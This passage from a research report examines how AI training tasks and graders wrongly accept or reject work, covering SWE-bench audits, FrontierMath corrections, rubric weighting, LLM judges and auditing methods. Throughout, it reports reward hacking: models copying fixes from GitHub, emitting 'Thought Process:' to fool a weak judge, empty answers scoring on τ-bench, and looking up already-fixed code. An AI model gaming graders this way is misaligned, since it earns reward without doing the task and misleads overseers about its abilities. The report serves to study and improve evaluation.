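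False rejects also hurt model performance in those runs. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than one trained on original tasks of similar difficulty. New tests that caught about a quarter of the false accepts made no detectable difference. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the benchmarks' own tests may not reveal a reduction in false accepts.

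### Program tests

Errors in software tests are easier to measure than errors in rubrics, because a researcher can run a disputed submission. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each condition in the hidden tests with the task's instructions. When either model flagged a condition as possibly unfair, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the instructions and ran the tests on them. By this method, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55 percent) had tests that rejected a correct fix. In about half of these tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions hadn't requested.

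The researchers also examined 1,854 different passing patches on 512 audited tasks and found that 26.1 percent broke something that had worked before. They could not determine whether another 37.3 percent were correct. Two of the researchers then checked samples without seeing the models' verdicts. Both found 33 of 45 suspect conditions open to interpretation. Of 15 supposed false accepts, one researcher confirmed 10 and the other 12. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, but they would still be high.

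*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub bug reports. The new tests showed that 28.4 percent of the 599 patches that had passed in Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, were wrong, as were 15.7 percent of the 584 that had passed in Verified, a version that people had screened. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two causes of such errors. Tests may never run the faulty code, or they may run it without checking the result closely enough.

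The number of flaws found in a grader also depends on which model looks for them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models try to pass 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4 percent of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 percent. Some of these differences may be harmless. Counting only differences on cases that the task descriptions mentioned, the figures were 8.2 and 21.8 percent. Even so, a weak model's failure to find flaws is poor evidence that a grader is safe for training a stronger one.

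### Rubrics

A rubric can have good criteria and still rank answers badly because of how it combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides the result by the total positive weight.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising the person to call an ambulance and 4 points for each of five lesser criteria, such as explaining possible causes. An answer that meets all the lesser criteria but never mentions an ambulance scores 20 out of 30. An answer that advises calling one and meets two lesser criteria scores 18. Training on this rubric would favour the first answer, even though every criterion is reasonable.

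Missing criteria are harder to notice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained with medical rubrics. A panel of three strong AI models compared its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when judging overall quality without it. The rubric evidently left out qualities that strongly affected the panel's overall judgments. But the panel included no doctors, so the result doesn't establish that the trained model's answers were worse for patients.

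Making a rubric clearer doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what people want. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human judgments made AI judges agree more with each other, but not more with people. The judges may have settled on a reading that differed from the human one.

### Language-model judges

A language model that applies a rubric or compares an answer with a reference can also misjudge whether the answer meets a sound criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared such judges with medical experts. Agreement ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent, but depended heavily on how it was defined. One judge matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority of experts only 51 percent.

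Overall agreement also doesn't show which way a judge errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, two researchers rated GPT-4o's answers against official ones. A model judge agreed with them on 88.3 percent of answers. It passed about 3 percent of the wrong answers but failed 15 percent of the right ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. In a mathematics study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judge had more false accepts (33.6 percent) than false rejects (16.2 percent). A simple program that compared final answers had no false accepts and 10.4 percent false rejects.

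Judges are less reliable on difficult criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) tested them on 3,486 judgments about whether an answer met a single criterion. GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 55.97 percent on the hard judgments, where guessing would give about 50. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best of 18 judges reached 84.81 percent. Partial credit also makes judging harder. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared three judges' verdicts on research reports with people's, using macro F1, a score up to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 on yes-or-no criteria, but 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly" was also an option.

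Tests on human-written answers may overstate how well a judge will do in training, where it sees only a model's answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini met a statistical standard for replacing an expert when grading human-written solutions but not when grading model-written ones. Its scores for whether the result was correct also correlated less strongly with human scores on model-written solutions (0.62) than on human-written ones (0.76).

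Developers sometimes report how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts, but this doesn't establish accuracy because a judge can repeat the same mistakes. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), one model judged the same 510 criteria five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 percent of them. Different models agree less. In *Autorubric* (2026), two models gave the same verdict on 78.5 percent of 2,793 judgments, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

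Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share errors just as workers do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = about 3.5

Some judges also have flaws that a model can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted single symbols, such as a colon, or stock openings with no answer after them 80.6 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6 percent of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The judge scored every task, so the model could earn a reward with those two words every time.

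### Graders are cheap to run

One large advantage of a grader over a label is that a buyer can run it thousands of times at little cost. The buyer can give it deliberately faulty submissions and see which ones pass, whereas asking the same worker about the same photograph again reveals little. *CodeContests+* (2025) tested graders for 10,166 programming-contest problems on 1.72 million submissions already marked right or wrong, and measured how often the graders accepted wrong submissions and rejected right ones.

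A buyer can also find many weak graders with a smaller test before paying for a training run. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The ranking of problems by this count closely matched their ranking by false accepts during training, with a correlation of 0.80.

Running a grader shows only which submissions it accepts, so somebody still has to determine whether each accepted submission is right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that false accepts can't be detected from a training record containing only submissions and the grader's verdicts. The record would be the same whether all the accepted submissions were right or some were wrong, so collecting more verdicts from the same grader doesn't help.

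Programming contests already have large stores of judged submissions, but a newly written task in law or finance has none. If a buyer wanted to test a grader on 200 submissions for such a task, and an expert needed ten minutes to judge each one, the judging would take about 33 hours, even if the grader could score all 200 in a few minutes.

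## What did audits of expert-written tasks and graders find?

The tasks and graders that developers buy for training are private, so outsiders can't audit them. The best available evidence comes from public benchmarks, the sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Purchased tasks may be better than public ones, because a developer can drop a task when its own models get odd results on it. They may also be worse, because only the vendor and the buyer look for faults, whereas anyone can report a fault in a public benchmark.

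### Two reviews of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from GitHub and scores its patch with hidden tests. Programmers originally wrote those tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks, in which 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Each developer first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already rated, much like the gold questions on a crowd platform. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for missing information in the description and for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

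At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3 percent of tasks and to the tests in 61.1 percent. OpenAI rejected 68.3 percent of the tasks in all and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original SWE-bench to 33.2 percent on the new benchmark.

By early 2026 the best models scored about 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified and were improving slowly. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious faults.

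| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the original fix | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never gives |
| Tests check things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* misreported 59.4 percent as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. That percentage covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and it amounts to 82 tasks. At least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are therefore flawed, and the share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

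*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) later estimated the rate of overly strict tests across all 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. The study counted only the tasks that both models flagged, which came to 117, or 23 percent. On tasks that earlier reviews had already classified, this method caught 89 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. Those were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

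### Why three reviewers missed the faults

Each of the 82 faulty tasks had passed review by three developers, any one of whom could have removed it. Suppose the roughly 1,038 tasks whose tests drew an objection in 2024 really were faulty. If each developer had independently missed 30 percent of faulty tasks, all three would have missed 2.7 percent, leaving about 29. OpenAI found 82, which would require each developer to have independently missed about 42 percent. Alternatively, the developers may have tended to miss the same tasks.

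OpenAI's account of the screening suggests several reasons. The developers had time to study each codebase but were not necessarily experts in it. OpenAI accepted tasks rated 1, which meant a minor fault, and the reviewers in 2026 may have judged some of those faults more severely. OpenAI also kept as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, and the tests for a longer task are more likely to require something the description leaves out.

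The developers in 2024 also had few working solutions to compare with the tests. The best AI system at the time solved 20 percent of SWE-bench, so reviewers mostly had to imagine correct fixes that a test might reject. Faulty tests are much easier to spot when a strong model has already written such a fix. In a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, an AI model compared each task's instructions with its tests and original fix. A separate audit of models' failed attempts then flagged 39 tasks that this comparison had missed.

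### How selecting hard questions selects wrong ones

Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong answer key. Models solve 90 percent of the 950 sound questions, leaving 95 unsolved. They also fail the 50 with wrong keys, because the right answer doesn't match the key. A developer who wants only hard questions keeps the 145 that models failed. Of these, 50 have wrong keys, so the error rate has risen from 5 to 34 percent.

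In general, if a share w of the drafts have wrong keys and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the questions that remain is

w / (w + (1 − w) × (1 − s))

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys among the unsolved questions, if 5% of drafts have them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 84% |

The same set of questions therefore looks worse as models improve. The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key, but they sometimes will, either by making the same mistake as the expert or by reproducing the published answer from their training data.

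A buyer that pays only for tasks its current model fails applies the same filter. It removes tasks whose graders accept wrong work, because models appear to solve them, and keeps tasks whose graders reject correct work. For the same reason, an audit of failed tasks, such as the 138 that OpenAI audited, will find mostly false rejects and provide little evidence about false accepts like those *UTBoost* found on SWE-bench Verified.

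Aggarwal and Hu compared their flags with the results of the 30 best systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard. By their measure, 85 percent of the tasks that none of these systems solved had overly strict tests, compared with 5 percent of the tasks that at least 90 percent of the systems solved.

Flagged tasks had success rates more than 50 percentage points below those of unflagged tasks at every level of difficulty, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because hard tasks attract more flags. Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the tests that the two models had objected to, then used the new tests to rescore 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 percent passed.

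Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Claude also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29 percent then passed, compared with 61 percent for the flagged tasks. The difference supports the flags, but some of the 61 percent may be wrong patches that the loosened tests no longer catch. If all of the 61 percent were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the systems would change rank.

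### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, the vendor whose contractors had helped train Gemini, had released this harder benchmark in 2025 with 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Deng and Da (2025) stated in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people had verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists three stages of human work: engineers built the software environment, experts wrote the problem statement and requirements, and people checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

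One day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required behaviour. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct program would fail. The audit relies heavily on Claude's judgment, but anybody can check these two examples against the task files.

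OpenAI then did its own audit and withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the steps:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731.
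3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1 percent.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two results. Some tests were too strict, some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and other prompts were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that asked for a single space where the hidden test required two. These three faults cause false rejects. The fourth, tests that cover too little, causes false accepts. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1 percent, so the agents may have missed many false accepts.

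The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so their review can't show how many faults the filter missed among the other 445, or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, because its Codex system had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index of coding agents.

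### How models pass broken tasks

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105.

A model can still pass a broken task if the tests cover too little, if it guesses an unstated detail that a strict test requires, or if it reproduces the original fix from its training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the Django software might have added this parameter around version 4.1, so the name probably came from its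 training data.

Models can also pass by copying. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Subtracting the broken tasks from the total can't correct a score, because some of them raise the score and others lower it. A strict test can also reward the wrong skill in training. If a test requires a function name that the task never states, the model is rewarded for recalling or guessing the name, and working fixes without it count as failures.

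### Scale's repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* is the closest thing to a reply from Scale, where nine of its eleven authors work. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something that the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
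| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check side details | 1 | 33 |
| Faults in the grading setup or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 repaired tasks are 66 percent of the benchmark, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues count a task as repaired if any of its own files changed. For 223 tasks, only the grading files changed, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Excluding those tasks leaves 257, or 35 percent. Some of the grading changes fixed wrong verdicts, so 35 percent isn't the exact share of broken tasks either.

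The team first repaired the software environments of 40 tasks, and engineers then revised 387 tasks that an automated audit had flagged. In a third round, two more audits by AI models flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on these tasks, about two hours each, and found the complaint unfounded in 45 cases. Most of the unfounded complaints claimed that the instructions gave away the solution.

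The engineers added missing requirements to the instructions but did not change the hidden tests to match the instructions. If the tests were at fault, they removed the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The team kept an edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

AI systems solved some tasks only after the tasks were repaired. One task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. A program that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No system in the team's audit had solved this task, but all five systems the team tried on the repaired version solved it. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no system had solved before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

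Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks. Its earlier failures were probably due largely to flaws in the tasks, but the new instructions also give more detail about what the tests require. The models may also have seen the public fixes in training.

### Questions that experts wrote from scratch

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro reuse tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Experts wrote the questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam to test AI models, so in that respect these two benchmarks are closer to the tasks that vendors sell.

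FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch released an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42 percent of them, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

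The reference site systems-analysis.ru gives the counts behind this figure.

| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Some corrections changed the wording of a problem, so the 42 percent figure isn't the share of answers that were wrong. Models' scores rose after the update, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A researcher who only wanted to know which model was better would have reached much the same conclusion with the faulty version.

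Training on it would have been riskier. When a problem has one exact answer and the expert's key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts any that repeats the expert's mistake, so a model is rewarded only for a wrong answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a set of 2,500 questions on many academic subjects. Its organisers used the selection filter deliberately, sending questions to human reviewers only if leading models had failed them. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, compared the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research and estimated that the research contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers. The exam's organisers partly replicated this result. The estimate covers only two subjects, so it shouldn't be applied to the whole exam, and published research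 can be wrong too.

Selection could explain much of that rate even if the experts were not unusually careless. If models solved 90 percent of the sound drafts, a 4 percent error rate among all drafts would produce a 29 percent error rate among the questions that survived. If models solved only half, about 17 percent of all drafts would need to have had wrong answers to produce the same rate.

### Faults in newer graders

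Newer benchmarks have problems too. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Its replacement was DeepSWE, which has hand-written checks. *Veritas* (2026) tested 106 DeepSWE tasks by deleting one block of code from each reference fix and running the checks on what was left. In 36 tasks, the shortened fix still got full marks. Some of the deleted blocks may have been unnecessary, so not all 36 results are necessarily grading errors.

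*Veritas* also tested 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which one model judges every answer. The judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 tasks, and in 47 it rejected a correct answer after the wording changed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 did better, with tests that accepted a deliberately damaged result in 6 of 66 tasks.

SWE-Gym is probably the closest public equivalent to purchased programming tasks, because developers use it for training. But experts did not screen its tasks, so the 55 percent rate of unfair tests that Zhang and colleagues found may be higher than a careful vendor's. To repair a task, Zhang and colleagues usually added the missing requirement to the instructions, then checked that the new text didn't reveal the solution and audited the task again. Only 184 of 588 attempts passed, and the team removed the other tasks from the set.

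## Which checks carry over to writing tasks and graders?

Most checks on labels have a counterpart for tasks and graders. But a check that is good at finding false accepts is often poor at finding false rejects, and vice versa, so one check is rarely enough.

| Check on labels | Counterpart | What it mainly finds | What it mainly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Running submissions already known to be right or wrong | Both errors, for the kinds of submission tried | Kinds nobody thought of |
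| Attention checks | Running empty, constant or random submissions | Graders that reward doing nothing | Anything subtler |
| Redundancy | Experts who solve the task from the instructions alone | Missing requirements and overly strict tests | Overly lenient tests |
| Spot checks | Reading attempts that passed and failed | Errors that models really make | Errors that appear later in training |
| Approval rate | The vendor's past acceptance rate | Very little | Whatever earlier buyers didn't check |
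| Keystroke records | Drafts and edit history | Text pasted in whole | Whether the task is any good |

### Running known submissions

The earlier task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, or an error if there isn't one. Suppose the worker's grader has three tests: [4, 9, 7] must give 7, [1, 2, 3, 4] must give 3, and [5] must produce the exact message "Need two distinct values". The buyer runs eight submissions through it, four of which are deliberately broken programs that still use the worker's error message. In mutation testing, software engineers run broken programs like these through a set of tests and score the set by the share it rejects.

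| Submission | Right verdict | Grader's verdict | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's reference solution | Pass | Pass | At least one solution works |
| Empty file | Fail | Fail | Doing nothing earns nothing |
| Broken: returns the largest number | Fail | Fail | The first list catches it |
| Broken: returns the second-smallest number | Fail | Fail | Only the second list catches it |
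| Broken: counts repeated numbers separately | Fail | **Pass** | No list has a repeated number |
| Broken: starts its search for the maximum at zero | Fail | **Pass** | No list is all negative |
| Valid: deletes every copy of the largest number and takes the largest of the rest | Pass | **Fail** | A test demands wording that the instructions don't give |
| Valid: goes through the list once, keeping the top two | Pass | **Fail** | The same |

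The grader rejects two of the four broken programs, so its mutation score is 50 percent. Adding the lists [9, 9, 7] and [−3, −5] raises the score to 100 percent.

The second valid program becomes useful once the buyer repairs the error test. Suppose she changes the test to accept any program that stops with an error, whatever the error's wording. The first valid program now passes, but the second still fails because it prints a message and ends normally. The instructions say only that the program "reports an error", so the buyer has to specify which kind she wants.

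A perfect mutation score means only that the tests caught the broken programs somebody tried. A program that stores the right answers to the five lists and guesses on all others would still pass. Some changes, such as sorting the list twice, are harmless, so a person has to look at each altered program that passes.

*SWE-ABS* applied this method to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the original tests never ran, then invented plausible wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 19.8 percent failed the new ones, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. The tests for previously unrun code caught wrongly passed patches in 198 tasks, and adding the tests based on invented patches raised this to 251.

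The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that, in 53 tasks, some tests required details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before computing the scores, but a buyer who skipped that step would have added false rejects to about a tenth of her tasks. Without those 53 tasks, the share of rejected patches falls to 15.2 percent.

Simpler submissions can reveal large faults in a grader. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes an agent that returned nothing, yet scored 38 percent on airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

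That paper introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, under which developers should also supply a working solver, keep the answers inaccessible to the model, measure test quality and investigate odd results in pilot runs. Seven of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed grading. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of models' performance by 33 percentage points.

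Running a correct solution more than once is also worthwhile. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a known-good patch needed more than one attempt on 23 occasions because the projects' own tests gave inconsistent results.

The buyer can test her collection of known submissions by deliberately breaking part of the grader and regrading them. If she removes a check and no verdict changes, the collection has no submission whose verdict depends on that check. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports 1,410 such alterations across 222 tasks, and each alteration changed at least one verdict. The benchmark had excluded 45 other tasks, so this result comes from a selected set.

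Known submissions also work for checking rubrics, although an expert has to write the submissions. In the earlier chest-pain example, the buyer could take an answer that meets every criterion and delete the advice to call an ambulance. The score falls, so the rubric appears to work. She finds the faulty weights only if she also scores a shorter answer that includes the advice and compares the two scores.

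### Solving the task from the instructions alone

The closest counterpart to asking several workers for a label is to have several experts attempt the task from the instructions, without the reference solution or the tests, and grade their work. An expert who solved the number task would probably fail on the error message, which would reveal that fault at once. Her attempt wouldn't reveal the missing lists, because a correct program passes with or without them.

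One expert may happen to choose a design that the tests accept. If the tests reject 30 percent of valid solutions, one valid solution exposes the problem 30 percent of the time, and three independent ones expose it 66 percent of the time. A solution can also fail because the expert made a mistake, so someone has to find out why it failed.

AI developers and vendors use this check on tasks that no model can solve. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted models to solve a task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder said that a task with no successes may be impossible, unless a second worker has solved it blind. Requiring some successes is a sensible way to filter out broken tasks, but a task with an overly lenient grader can easily pass.

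Having experts read a task is cheaper than having them solve it, but readers often disagree. For *No More, No Less* (2026), four computer-science researchers independently reviewed each of 89 tasks and answered five questions about it. All four approved 29 tasks, all four objected to three, and they split on the other 57. Some objections meant only that a reviewer was unsure. The first author revised the tasks and sent them back until every objector was satisfied.

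A second grader, written by another expert who hasn't seen the first, can expose tests that are too lenient or too strict. The buyer runs both graders on the same attempts, and someone investigates each attempt where the verdicts differ. The second expert should work from the instructions, because if both experts copy details from the same reference solution, their graders will reject the same valid alternatives.

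### Reading what models submitted

To spot-check a grader, the buyer should read model attempts, sampling passes and failures separately. If models pass 5 percent of the time, 100 random attempts will include only about five passes, too few to learn much about false accepts.

The people Barber and Denain questioned consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task. In one example, a model looks up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. The resulting patch looks good, so the cheating is visible only in the record of the attempt. One founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

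Reading a model's attempts can also show that it scored well for a trivial reason. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic employee who was about to report a large improvement in a new model. He read the attempts first and found that the model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared when he fixed the fault. In *Async-RBench* (2026), by contrast, human reviewers agreed with the automated grading on 96.6 percent of the items they sampled, and every disagreement came from a failure of outside infrastructure.

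Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, automated this kind of reading for attempts that had passed:

1. An AI agent sets up three copies of the software, one with the model's patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither.
2. It lists the requirements in the instructions and writes tests for those that the patch may violate.
3. It keeps a test only if the reference fix passes and the model's patch fails.
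4. A second agent reads the instructions, without relying on the reference fix, and decides whether the test is fair.

This audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4 percent) across five programming benchmarks. The rate was 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand to avoid such errors. When Yao and colleagues applied the *SWE-ABS* method to three of the benchmarks, it caught only 9.9 percent of the attempts their audit had rejected. Tests written before anyone sees an attempt apparently miss most of the mistakes that models later make.

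AI agents made all these judgments, so the 34.4 percent depends on how the second agent read the instructions. The 7.6 percent for SWE-bench Verified is also well below the 19.8 percent in *SWE-ABS*. The two studies tested different patches, and Yao and colleagues tried not to count a patch as wrong when the instructions were ambiguous. The true share of wrong passes on that benchmark is still uncertain.

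A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, it caught 72.4 percent of the attempts that the full audit rejected, at 15.4 percent of the cost. But the full audit rejected only about half of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected. Reusing tests makes a slightly unfair test more damaging, because it applies to every attempt at the task instead of just one.

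### Having models audit the task files

Language models can also compare the instructions, reference solution and grader before anybody attempts the task. Task writers are bad at this because they know what they meant. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that had passed several rounds of expert review. The instructions asked for a list of drugs in a chemical notation called SMILES, but the grader searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet". The benchmark's developers confirmed this and 11 other faults that the audit had found.

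To measure how much such audits miss, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 faults. Phylo, where four of the six researchers work, had published the corrected set. The best of five models identified 13 of the faults exactly, and the five together identified 20. If the models had missed faults independently, together they would have missed only about one instead of four, so they tended to miss the same ones. The models also found issues that the experts had left alone. For example, all five flagged a reference program that dropped two samples, although the instructions didn't mention dropping any.

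The five models produced 383 findings on those tasks. Of these, 272 didn't match the experts' corrections, and the researchers sorted them in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. They judged 24 to be strong candidates, describing five separate problems. That pace may be enough to discard a trivial complaint, but it is hardly enough to settle a dispute over a statistical method.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which flagged major faults in 25.7 percent of them.

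| Test of the audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Known faults in Terminal-Bench 2 that it found | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Sampled major findings from 12 benchmarks that people fully confirmed | 73% of 56 |
| Sampled major findings from SWE-bench Verified that people fully confirmed | 92% of 25 |

The first and third results come from audits in which the model could also read records of attempts. On average, only about half of the major faults found in these audits were also rated major when the model read the task files alone. A buyer who audits a task before the first training run should therefore audit it again once there are attempts to read.

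### Vendor records and edit histories

A vendor's acceptance rate, like a worker's approval rate, counts unchecked tasks as good. Suppose a buyer accepts 980 of 1,000 tasks, then examines a random 50 of the accepted tasks and finds faults in 10. The acceptance rate is 98 percent, but the closer check suggests that only about 80 percent of the accepted tasks are sound, which is the more useful figure to keep.

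Selling the same task to several AI developers could make this worse, because each buyer may assume that another has tested it. Barber and Denain report that vendors sell some tasks this way and charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights.

A task's file history serves the same purpose as a keystroke record. It can show that a worker pasted in 40 tests at once, or that she wrote the reference solution after the tests and adjusted it until it passed. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), human reviewers checked whether each task's author had followed a policy on AI use. As with keystrokes, a worker can get around the check by retyping a chatbot's text or inventing a few drafts. File history also matters less for tests than keystroke records do for opinions, because a pasted test may be good, and the buyer can run it to find out.

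### Tasks and graders that a model drafted

One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". Some of that use is harmless. A model can tidy the instructions, suggest broken programs for mutation testing, or produce 200 lists whose right answers come from a reference program that an expert has checked. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generated tests for 26,600 programming problems. Among the model-written programs that passed these tests, the share that were correct was 11 percentage points higher than with existing tests. Training with the new tests also produced better models.

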